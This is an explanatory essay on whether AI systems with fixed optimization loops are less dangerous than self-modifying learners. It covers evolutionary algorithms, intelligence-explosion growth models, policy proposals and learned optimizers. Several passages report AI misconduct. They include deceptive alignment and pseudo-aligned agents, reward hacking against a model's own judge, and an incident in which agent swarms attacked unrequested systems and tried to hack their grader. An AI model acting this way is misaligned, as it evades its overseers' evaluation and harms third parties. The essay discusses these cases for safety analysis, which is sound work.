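# Are Systems with Fixed Optimization Loops Less Dangerous than Self-Modifying Learners?

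## What is fixed, what can change, and what counts as dangerous

An optimization loop is a repeated cycle that proposes candidates, scores them and keeps some to build on. Such loops produce most modern AI systems. An evolutionary algorithm copies programs or designs with random changes and keeps the copies that score well. Gradient-based training repeatedly adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network to lower its error. Usually engineers write the rules of the loop once, and the rules stay fixed for the whole run. A smaller and newer group of systems can rewrite some of these rules during the run, including those that govern their own further improvement.

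People have worried about self-rewriting systems since at least the 1960s, when I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", as Yampolskiy (2015) recounts in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. A system with an unchanging loop may be safer, but "fixed" can describe several different parts of a system, and "dangerous" covers at least three different worries.

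### A loop small enough to follow by hand

A program starts with a string of 100 bits, each set to 0 or 1 at random. A string's score is its number of ones. At each step, the program copies the string, flipping each bit independently with probability 1/100, so the copy differs from the original in one place on average. If the copy scores at least as high as the original, it replaces the original; otherwise the program discards it. This is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, named for its one parent (the original) and one child (the copy). *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (Hwang and Witt, 2019) describes it as probably the most fundamental search method in the theory of evolutionary algorithms.

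To estimate how long it takes to reach all ones, suppose the string has n bits, k of them still zero. The copy certainly improves if exactly one of those zeros flips and nothing else does, which happens with probability (k/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. That is at least k/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. With 50 zeros left out of 100, the chance is about 18%, so a gain comes at least every five or six steps on average. With one zero left, the chance is 0.37% and the average wait is 270 steps. The waits add up to a total that grows as e·n·ln n, or about 1,250 steps for n = 100. A sharper formula that Hwang and Witt quote subtracts 1.89n and adds some small terms, which lowers the total to about 1,069 steps, roughly a quarter of them spent on the last bit.

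There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, so a thousand steps is far fewer than guessing would take. Yet the program contains no description of the all-ones string and no plan for reaching it. The direction comes entirely from the evaluator, the part of a loop that scores candidates. Here the evaluator is a count of ones; in other systems it is a fitness function, a suite of software tests, a reward signal or another AI model acting as judge. The flip rate, the count and the rule for keeping a copy never change during the run. This is therefore a fixed loop, meaning that its rules for proposing, scoring and selecting candidates stay the same throughout.

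*Runtime Analysis for Self-adaptive Mutation Rates* (Doerr, Witt and Yang, 2018) studies a loop that can change a small part of itself. Each string carries its own flip rate, which changes randomly along with the bits. In each round the parent produces λ children, and the best child replaces it. A rate that suits the current stage of the search tends to produce good children, which carry the rate forward. If λ is at least some constant times ln n, the expected number of evaluations is of order nλ/log λ + n log n. Badkobeh, Lehre and Sudholt had already shown that no algorithm in the same broad class can beat that order. With the usual fixed rate, the first term is larger by a factor of log log λ, so letting the rate change gives a small gain.

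The editable rate can also cause a new kind of failure. Doerr and colleagues warn against pairing it with a rule that never gives up the best string found so far. Under that rule, a string with a high score but a far too high flip rate produces almost only damaged children. The program rejects them, and because the rate can change only when the program accepts a child, the bad rate stays. The search can then take exponential time, even on the count-the-ones problem. Their version avoids this by always discarding the parent. The designers still fix the scoring, the number of children, the way rates mutate, and a rule that breaks ties in favour of lower rates.

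### The parts a system can edit

The search in the bit-string example produces an inert object, but in AI a search more often produces something that acts. The outer loop is the procedure that produces or selects a system, such as an evolutionary algorithm or gradient-based training. If the resulting system learns or plans while it runs, it is an inner learner. Many current examples are agents, which are language models that run inside ordinary software and repeatedly observe, use tools and check results.

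Such a system has more to edit than a flip rate. The parts below run roughly from the most superficial to the most consequential.

1. Outputs: a draft answer, a plan or a candidate program, revised during one task.
2. Memory and prompts: stored notes and standing instructions that carry over to later tasks.
3. Weights: the numbers inside a neural network that training sets.
4. Agent code: the tools, control flow and error handling around the model.
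5. The meta agent: the part of a self-improving system that proposes changes to agents.
6. The choice of parents: the rule that picks which earlier candidates to build on, often out of an archive, a stored collection from which the search can branch again.
7. The evaluator: whatever decides that one candidate is better than another.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar order, from outputs through the model and its surrounding software to the "improver". The improver includes everything that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Splitting it into parts is useful because a system may be free to rewrite its meta agent but have no access to its evaluator.

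How long an edit lasts also matters. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that revised outputs disappear when the task ends, weight updates made during use last for a session, and changes to the surrounding software accumulate indefinitely. Weight changes from a separate training phase also persist.

Five familiar kinds of system fall at different places on the list.

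| System | What changes | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical genetic algorithm | Outputs: a population of candidate strings | Rules for mutation and recombination, choice of parents, evaluator |
| Self-play game learning | Weights, and with them the opponent in training | Learning algorithm, rules of the game |
| Frozen language model | Outputs; also memory and prompts, if it has a store to write to | Weights |
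| Language model proposing programs to a fixed evaluator | Outputs: the archive of programs | Weights, choice of parents, evaluator |
| Agent that edits its own code | Prompts, memory and agent code; sometimes the meta agent | Weights, choice of parents, evaluator |

Self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against versions of itself, is the clearest example of a fixed learning algorithm producing a strong system. It produced superhuman players of Go and chess, and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that their learning algorithms were fixed and human-designed throughout.

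A frozen model is a trained model whose weights do not change while people use it, but its performance and behaviour still can. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) collects methods that improve a frozen model's performance by giving it more computation, through longer reasoning, many attempts with a vote or a checker to choose among them, or a search through partial solutions. In some comparisons, a smaller model that uses extra computation well outperforms a much larger one. The survey also covers memory methods such as Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a language model distils problem-solving strategies after each task into a file that it consults on later ones. The model's behaviour can therefore change as the file does, even though its weights stay the same.

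FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems, are the standard examples of a language model proposing programs to a fixed evaluator. The model writes variations on earlier programs, the evaluator runs and scores them, and the high-scoring ones are stored in an archive. The programs can be novel, but the rules for proposing, scoring and keeping them remain largely as the engineers wrote them. The leading examples of agents that edit their own code are the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites a coding agent using a fixed instruction-writing step, and Hyperagents makes that step editable too.

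### Two ends of a range

Some systems on the list are hard to classify as either fixed loops or self-modifying learners. A self-modifying learner can change the procedure it uses to improve, as well as its answers or skills. The bit string with its own flip rate qualifies in a very small way, because one number in its rule for proposing candidates can change. A frozen language model with a large, writable memory changes far more in practice, but it cannot change the procedure that trained it.

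*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) describes four grades of system, ordered by how much can change. In the first, the system follows a workflow that its designers set before the task began. In the second, it can revise the workflow during the task in response to feedback. In the third, a fixed updater uses the agent's experience to change the agent's model or software. In the fourth, the updater also changes with experience.

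Even there, something stays fixed, because whatever revises the updater follows a procedure of its own. Adding another layer to improve that procedure moves the problem up a level, and Zhang and colleagues call the result an infinite regress. To avoid it, they put the meta agent in the same editable program as the agent it improves, so that it can rewrite itself. They still kept the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model and the number of rounds out of its reach, and in their main experiments the choice of parents as well. Their reasons were safety, preventing the system from gaming its evaluation, and keeping runs comparable. They write, "Every implemented system has some fixed boundary", and their examples include hardware and the objective.

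"Fixed loop" and "self-modifying learner" describe the ends of a range, and most systems of practical interest fall between them. Asking which parts of itself a system can edit is usually more informative than choosing one of the two labels.

### Repeated improvement and recursive improvement

Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as X₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ), where Xₖ is the thing being improved at round k, Φₖ is the feedback on it, and Iₖ is the improver. In a fixed loop, the improver stays the same every round, though X may keep improving for a very long time. In recursive self-improvement, improvements also make the system better at producing further improvements, so later improvers outperform earlier ones.

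Making an improver editable does not necessarily make it better. An edit can make it worse, as with the bit string that had a ruinous flip rate, and even helpful edits can run out. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own source code. Each pass improves the program that makes the improvements. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain.

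Recursive improvement can also happen without a single program that modifies its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that it can run through a whole research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Chen, Wang and Qu mention that algorithms discovered by FunSearch and AlphaEvolve feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. A laboratory may therefore be changing its own development process even if each such system it uses runs a fixed loop.

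Showing that a system's improver has itself improved requires what Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call a swap test. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the successors they produce. A rising benchmark score is not enough, because a fixed improver can also produce real gains that accumulate from round to round and recur when the run starts over. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 studies in full. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points at a matched budget, so the claim of recursive improvement remains untested for most of these systems.

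Authors also disagree about which distinction matters most. Chen, Wang and Qu focus on the evaluator. They separate "bounded self-refinement", which works against a fixed external evaluator, from an open-ended kind that changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed outside anchor. On that reading, an agent that rewrites its own code under an unchanging test suite is much less open-ended than the term "self-modifying" suggests.

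### Open-endedness

A different property often gets mixed up with self-modification. Open-endedness is the continued production of artifacts that an observer finds both new and learnable. The definition comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, who state it formally. An observer watches a system's artifacts arrive one after another and keeps a statistical model that predicts later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error when the observer, having seen everything up to time t, predicts the artifact of a later time T. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

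- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

Each condition excludes some systems that meet the other. Random static on a television is learnable up to a point, but it isn't open-ended, because once the observer has worked out its statistics, no later frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the set to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, every switch is a surprise, but the result still isn't open-ended because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

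Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge space of simulated 3D tasks, whose novelty begins to level off after about a month of training. The bit-string search has a far shorter horizon, because once it reaches all ones, it keeps the same string for ever.

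AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, counts as open-ended on this definition. Successive versions found winning moves that professionals would rarely have played. People who studied those moves got better against the program, but later versions still beat them. Hughes and colleagues add that this happened within one narrow domain. AlphaGo learned by self-play under a human-designed learning algorithm, so a system can be open-ended without being able to alter its own loop.

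### Three questions about danger

A system's capability limits the harm it can do, whatever its goal. In 2015, Yampolskiy expected ordinary evolutionary algorithms to meet diminishing returns after finding the easy improvements, and reported the theory that recursively self-improving systems would avoid them. He described such systems as purely theoretical, with no working example, so his contrast is a prediction to check against later systems.

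Training may not determine what a system will aim at in new conditions, because an evaluator scores behaviour only in the situations that come up during training, and several different aims can earn the same score there. In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different aim from the intended one. The problem is more serious if the trained system is a learned optimizer (or mesa-optimizer), which itself searches for ways to reach some objective.

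Reward hacking is a separate fault, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe two experiments in which the score did not reflect actual performance. In one, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but its accuracy on hidden tests did not improve. In the other, a robot's revised skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task. If a system can rewrite itself, its goals might also change. Yampolskiy asks whether some segments of code, such as the encoded goals, would have to stay the same from one generation to the next.

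A safety test examines one version of a system, so its results may no longer hold once the system changes. Yampolskiy argues that a mathematical proof of safety applies only to the source code it was written for and must be redone after a change, though he suspects that re-proving slightly altered code is easier than starting afresh. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) includes lasting change in its definition of a self-evolving agent: modifications persist across sessions and affect later behaviour. Memory alone can make test results out of date, because a model that writes notes to itself can start to behave differently even though its weights are frozen. The problem is worse when the evaluator can also change, since the same test result may then mean different things at different times. In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) regard the risk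 as greater for systems that can alter which behaviours earn rewards.

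## The case that a fixed loop is safer

The argument for fixed loops combines claims that writers on AI have usually made separately. It has three premises:

1. A procedure that never changes meets diminishing returns.
2. Catastrophe requires capability well beyond anything that people have tested.
3. Editing the procedure lets gains compound, because each improvement makes later ones easier to find.

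If all three premises hold, a fixed loop tends to level off before it produces anything catastrophic. A self-modifying learner may not, so the fixed loop is less dangerous. The premises are about how far and how fast a system's capability grows, not its goals. A separate argument rests on testing and would hold even if self-modification brought no gains.

### Machines that design machines

The third premise goes back to the "intelligence explosion" that Good described in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. These could be entirely new, so the argument does not require any system to modify itself.

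Good was arguing about the machine's power, and he included safety as a condition. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes the passage in full, but the version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops just before the condition. Good also did not think slower development was safer. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

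Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term "recursive self-improvement", contrasted fixed and editable optimization procedures in his 2008 essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. The essay distinguishes a process from what it produces. Natural selection produced cats, for example, but cats do not alter how natural selection works. A few innovations, including cells, DNA and sexual recombination, did change the process, and each began a new epoch in the history of life. Human science also builds on itself, but it still relies on a brain with the same basic structure as the first farmers' brains. Yudkowsky calls such an unaltered level "protected". An AI that understood and rewrote its own source code would have no protected level doing the optimizing, so he expected its growth to look completely different from anything in Earth's history.

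The same essay undercuts the first premise. According to Yudkowsky, Earth's optimizers have worked at a roughly constant rate, but their products have appeared faster and faster because each innovation makes others possible. Natural selection produced the human brain under a rule that hardly changed. The bit-string search slows down because it has a single target and fewer and fewer zeros remain to correct, not because its rule is fixed. An AI system's fixed loop could resemble either case, depending on its task and evaluator. Whether a fixed rule must eventually stop producing anything new is a separate question, and partly a mathematical one. Yudkowsky also warned that analogies like these are "at best good for qualitative predictions".

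*[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes a bolder claim, made on 1 December 2008, that a process good at developing other processes should either stall or explode when it works on itself, and is extremely unlikely to progress at a human pace. The dispute that followed in the comments on the blog Overcoming Bias was also about speed. One reader argued that research concentrated on a single subject brings only logarithmic returns, so steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, and gave computer chips as an example. Yudkowsky replied that history had nearly ruled out a law of diminishing returns strong enough to matter, and asked why an AI would not remove anything else that slowed it down.

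Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. In their view, a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, for the same reason that television static is not. This supports the case for fixed loops only if a fixed loop cannot be open-ended and a system short of superhuman intelligence cannot do great harm. AlphaGo is a counterexample to the first assumption, though only within Go, and Hughes and colleagues do not argue for the second. The routes to open-endedness they recommend include reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, both of which can run under fixed rules. They contrast learning from a fixed dataset with generating new experience, which both fixed and self-modifying loops can do.

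They warn that open-ended systems add risks to those of existing models because these systems are increasingly unpredictable by design, often lack a clear objective that people could adjust, and may produce things their overseers no longer understand. This gives some reason to expect a system that is not open-ended to be easier to supervise.

### How strongly gains compound

A short equation makes the third premise more precise. Let C be a system's capability, starting at 1, and let it grow at the rate

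dC/dt = Cʳ.

The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r = 0, the system improves at the same rate however capable it becomes, as it would if the improver never changed and the problems stayed equally hard. If improvements get harder to find and nothing compensates, r is negative. For r = 1 the solution is C = eᵗ, and for any other r it is C = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)).

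| r | Kind of growth | C at t = 10 | Time to reach C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than linear | 4.6 | about 5,000 |
| 0 | Linear | 11 | 99 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 36 | 18 |
| 1 | Exponential | about 22,000 | 4.6 |
| 2 | Diverges at t = 1 | none | 0.99 |

Small differences in r near 1 have very large effects. At t = 10, capability is 1,024 if r = 0.9 and has just become infinite if r = 1.1. The equation also leaves more room for a middle course than Yudkowsky's claim suggests, because capability neither stalls nor explodes for any r between 0 and 1.

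*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows where r might come from, using an economic theory of research. In that theory, progress is proportional to L^λ · C^(1 − β), where L is the amount of research labour. The parameter λ is at most 1 and reflects duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice the progress. The parameter β is above 0 and reflects ideas becoming harder to find. With a constant number of human researchers, the exponent on C is 1 − β. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, L rises in proportion to C, and the exponent becomes

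r = 1 + λ − β.

The feedback therefore adds λ. For illustration, if β = 1, human research alone gives r = 0, while AI research gives r = 0.5 if λ = 0.5 and r = 1 if λ = 1. Growth faster than exponential requires λ to exceed β, and r cannot quite reach 2. In this version, C measures how efficiently AI uses its computers, so the result is an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but not necessarily in its intelligence.

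The value of r depends on how well research divides among many workers, how quickly ideas run out and how much of the work AI can do, all of which researchers have to measure. The formula has no term for whether a system is allowed to edit itself. Yampolskiy's compiler, for example, had full access to its own code but a low r, because it ran out of improvements to itself after a few passes. A laboratory where every training run follows fixed rules can still have a high r, provided that AI designs the next run.

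There is little evidence on the real value of r. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate for the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models made about as much benchmark progress in one year as had previously taken two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. This estimate covers only one speed-up, and finding r requires knowing how the speed-up changes as the models improve. Salvaggio doubts that it will keep growing, partly because of a study from summer 2026 in which AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents could engineer experiments but were poor at recognizing that an approach had failed. If AI can do only part of the research, L grows more slowly than C, and r is lower than the formula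 suggests.

The infinity in the table's last row also needs a caveat, because real improvement comes in cycles that each take time. With r = 2 and cycles of fixed length, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. It passes three million after five cycles but never becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. A minimum cycle time rules that out, but growth can still be much faster than exponential.

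### A system that stays as tested

The argument from testing does not depend on the value of r. Suppose a developer tests a system and finds that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. If the system never changes, its users get exactly what the developer tested. But if it edits itself, and each edit independently has a 1% chance of destroying the tested property, the chance that the property survives 100 edits is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This is true whether or not the edits also make the system more capable. Product rules that treat locked software differently from adaptive software rest on similar reasoning.

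This argument supports a fixed system rather than a fixed loop. A training procedure with unchanging rules still alters the network's weights at every step, so a test from last month may not describe this month's model. A developer could also let a self-modifying process run, freeze the result, switch off its memory and test it. The system would then stay as tested, even though an editable loop produced it. Testing a frozen system still doesn't show how it will behave in situations the test left out.

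### Proposals to restrict self-improvement

Several policy proposals address self-improvement specifically. In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under one of its red lines, AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, unless people explicitly approve and help. This red line does not match the boundary between fixed and editable loops. An AI that launched an ordinary training run for its own successor without permission would cross it, while a self-modifying learner that people had approved and were helping would not.

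The other four lines concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these. They apply to every system, however it was produced. IDAIS also puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and gave recursive self-improvement as the first of two reasons (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic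 countries, and coordination with other governments. The evaluators would assess training pipelines as well as finished models, which partly addresses the problem that a test covers only one version. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, but he did not propose halting training.

Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. He still regarded stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei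 outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

Such a rule applies to a laboratory's whole research process, whether or not any model can edit itself. It also sets a minimum time per cycle, which prevents the vertical asymptote but not the jump from 1 to 3 million in five cycles. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also lists a direct cap on capability gains per month, which would limit growth whatever the value of r.

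### From slower to safer

Rapid improvement can itself make AI more dangerous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives several reasons. Capability may grow faster than safety research and public understanding. Larger jumps between releases leave society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A lead of a few months also becomes a larger advantage, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A fixed loop that improves slowly reduces all three problems.

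But slower growth may only postpone the danger. Suppose a system can do catastrophic harm once C reaches 100. Exponential growth gets there at t = 4.6 and linear growth at t = 99. Even with r = −1, where every gain takes longer than the one before, C passes 100 after about 5,000 units of time. The delay helps if people use it to make the system safer. The loop itself prevents the harm only if progress stops before C reaches 100.

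The first premise does not establish that. Diminishing returns slow progress but can still allow unlimited growth. Even if a loop has a definite ceiling, that ceiling may be too high to be safe. The bit-string search slows sharply near the end but still reaches the best possible score. Self-play under fixed learning algorithms surpassed the best human players of Go and chess, so fixed loops don't naturally stop at human ability either.

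The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Amodei's plan because nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 km/h to 50 does not avert the danger if the driver cannot see the edge, and he considers Anthropic's 14-day wait closer to slowing to 85. If there are six more model generations, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total 84 days.

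The other reason Amodei gave for slowing down also seems to weaken the second premise, that catastrophe lies well beyond tested capability. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them. Amodei's account does not mention the agents rewriting their own code or training. The economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

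## The case that a fixed loop gives little protection

The opposing case is that a simple outer loop that never changes can still produce an inner learner that plans, adapts and picks up skills while it runs. The learner's abilities need not resemble the loop's. Its aims are also a problem, because the loop shapes them only in situations where the evaluator scored the learner. If these claims are right, keeping the loop's rules fixed leaves most of the danger in place.

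### Learned optimizers

The usual form of the argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. This definition depends on how a system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it and not by the cap.

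Gradient-based training is an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights. The network it finds may sometimes be an optimizer too, for example if it predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. The system then has two objectives. The base objective is the criterion the training loop uses to select networks, such as a reward. The learned objective (or mesa-objective) is the criterion the network uses to select its own actions. Engineers write the base objective but not the learned one, and training keeps any learned objective that produces good scores.

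Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with a maze. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn identical scores, so more training on the same mazes cannot separate them. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the first agent walks to the door, and the second walks just as competently to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the second agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere.

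In this example the loop never changed and the evaluator made no mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish outer alignment, the match between the base objective and what the programmers want, from inner alignment, the match between the learned objective and the base objective. A perfect evaluator solves only the outer problem. They also describe an extreme inner failure, deceptive alignment, in which a capable network learns to behave as if it were aligned while keeping a different objective.

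To explain why training might produce an optimizer at all, they offer a small model. It measures optimization in bits, one for each halving of the set of candidate policies. The outer loop has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of search while it runs costs f(x), and the remaining bits go into tuning the network's fixed habits. If there are N situations that each need a different policy, the tuning has to be divided among them, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it meets. Each situation therefore receives

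(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this largest. Suppose, for illustration, that P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Number of situations, N | Best x | Bits per situation with no search | Bits per situation at the best x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

Search hardly helps with 10 situations, but with 1,000 the loop does best by using its whole budget to build a searcher. The pressure to build one comes from the variety of the tasks, and the formula has no term for whether the loop can edit itself. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, including that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. They also expect memory and a preference for compact networks to favour learned optimizers, and a penalty on running time to discourage them. Training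 each system on a narrow range of tasks should also discourage them.

All of this is theory. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues wrote that current systems did not produce dangerous learned optimizers and that nobody knew whether future ones would. They also thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimizer, because researchers understood so little of what happens inside one. But the maze problem does not require a learned optimizer, since an agent with a fixed habit of approaching red things would fail in the same way without searching for anything.

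### What natural selection shows

Natural selection is the main example of a simple loop with a sophisticated product. Roughly, it keeps the variants that leave more copies of their genes. Plants mostly carry out responses that selection has already tuned. Humans also search for their own plans, so they can do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. But they generally don't care how common their genes are. Some choose to have no children because this serves their own objectives, even though it is a very poor way to spread their genes.

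The example shows that a process without foresight can produce a learner far more capable than itself, and that the learner's aims can differ from the criterion that selected it. We cannot infer from it how likely machine training is to do the same, because evolution had an enormous amount of time and human-level planning is the only case of its kind. Natural selection is also not a perfectly fixed loop. Besides the innovations that Yudkowsky listed, the environment that determines fitness keeps changing. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

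### Learning with frozen weights

Human brains change physically as they learn, so evolution leaves open whether a network can learn after training has ended and its weights are frozen. It can, if something other than the weights stores what it has learned. A recurrent network passes a set of numbers, its activations, from each step to the next:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁),

where h is the activations, a the last action and r the reward that followed. Training determines F. Afterwards F stays the same, but h depends on everything the network has experienced since its last reset, and so does its next action.

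In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested this on a two-armed bandit. Each of two levers pays out with its own unknown probability, and the player has 100 pulls per round to earn as much as possible. The player has to try both levers to find the better one, but each pull of the worse lever lowers expected earnings. The researchers trained a small recurrent network for 20,000 rounds, with new probabilities each round, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the network to earn more reward. They then set the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new rounds.

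The network still learned which lever was better after the researchers froze its weights. The best-tuned versions lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two human-designed methods with theoretical guarantees, though more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When the researchers removed reward information from the network's input, its performance fell to chance. It was therefore learning from rewards within each round, using a procedure that nobody had programmed and that can be quite different from the algorithm that trained it.

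A learned procedure can also use patterns that general-purpose methods ignore. In another version of the task, one lever pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%. A player who knows this can be 90% sure after one win that the lever is the good one, and about 99% sure after two wins in a row. UCB and Thompson sampling treat the levers as unrelated, so they learn more slowly. Wang and colleagues trained networks on linked levers like these to show that the learned procedure adapts to the structure of its training tasks. This is also a limitation, because the procedure may work poorly on other tasks.

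In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) independently used a slow, general-purpose algorithm to train a network that runs a fast algorithm in its activations. On small new problems, the fast algorithm performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with optimality guarantees. The method also worked on a vision-based navigation task.

Large language models do something similar with text. A model can read a few worked examples in its prompt and then do the same task on a new case, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made it widely known, was trained to predict text under a fixed rule and picked up the ability to learn from examples in the process.

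Activations can therefore change a frozen model's behaviour, much as a memory file can. Developers can reset the activations to return the system to the state they tested, but between resets, tests cover only the histories the testers tried.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

Wang's network kept its learning procedure to itself. A team at Google DeepMind went further and used a fixed outer procedure to discover a separate learning rule that can train new agents. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) call the result DiscoRL. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a human expert writes the equations that turn experience into changes in an agent's weights. In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network does that job. It starts with random weights, so at first it is a useless rule, and it improves through a repeated cycle:

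1. Many agents each act in their own environment. Besides choosing actions, every agent outputs extra predictions whose meaning nobody has specified.
2. The meta-network reads a short stretch of an agent's outputs and rewards, and produces targets for its behaviour and its predictions.
3. The agent's weights move toward those targets.
4. The outer procedure measures how well the updated agents perform and works out how a small change in the meta-network would have improved them.
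5. It makes that change, and the cycle starts again.

Step 4 uses the chain rule. If η stands for the meta-network's weights, θ for an agent's weights and J for the reward the agent earns, then

∇J(η) ≈ E[(∇η θ)(∇θ J)].

The first factor is how the rule affects the agent, and the second is how the agent's weights affect its reward. The outer procedure computes this over a window of updates, so it can improve the rule before an agent finishes learning.

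Researchers discovered the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a detailed summary of the work, it reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of its scores) of 13.86 on those games and beat the published human-designed rules. Because it was discovered on those games, its results on other games are better evidence of how well it generalizes. Disco57 also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in its discovery, and placed third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, discovered using a wider set of environments, did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. Finding it took 60 hours on 2,048 specialized processor cores.

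People still designed the agents' architecture, the general form of the updates and the outer procedure. Oh and colleagues found that the discovered part's predictions contain information about upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions will be, but no one has fully explained what each prediction means.

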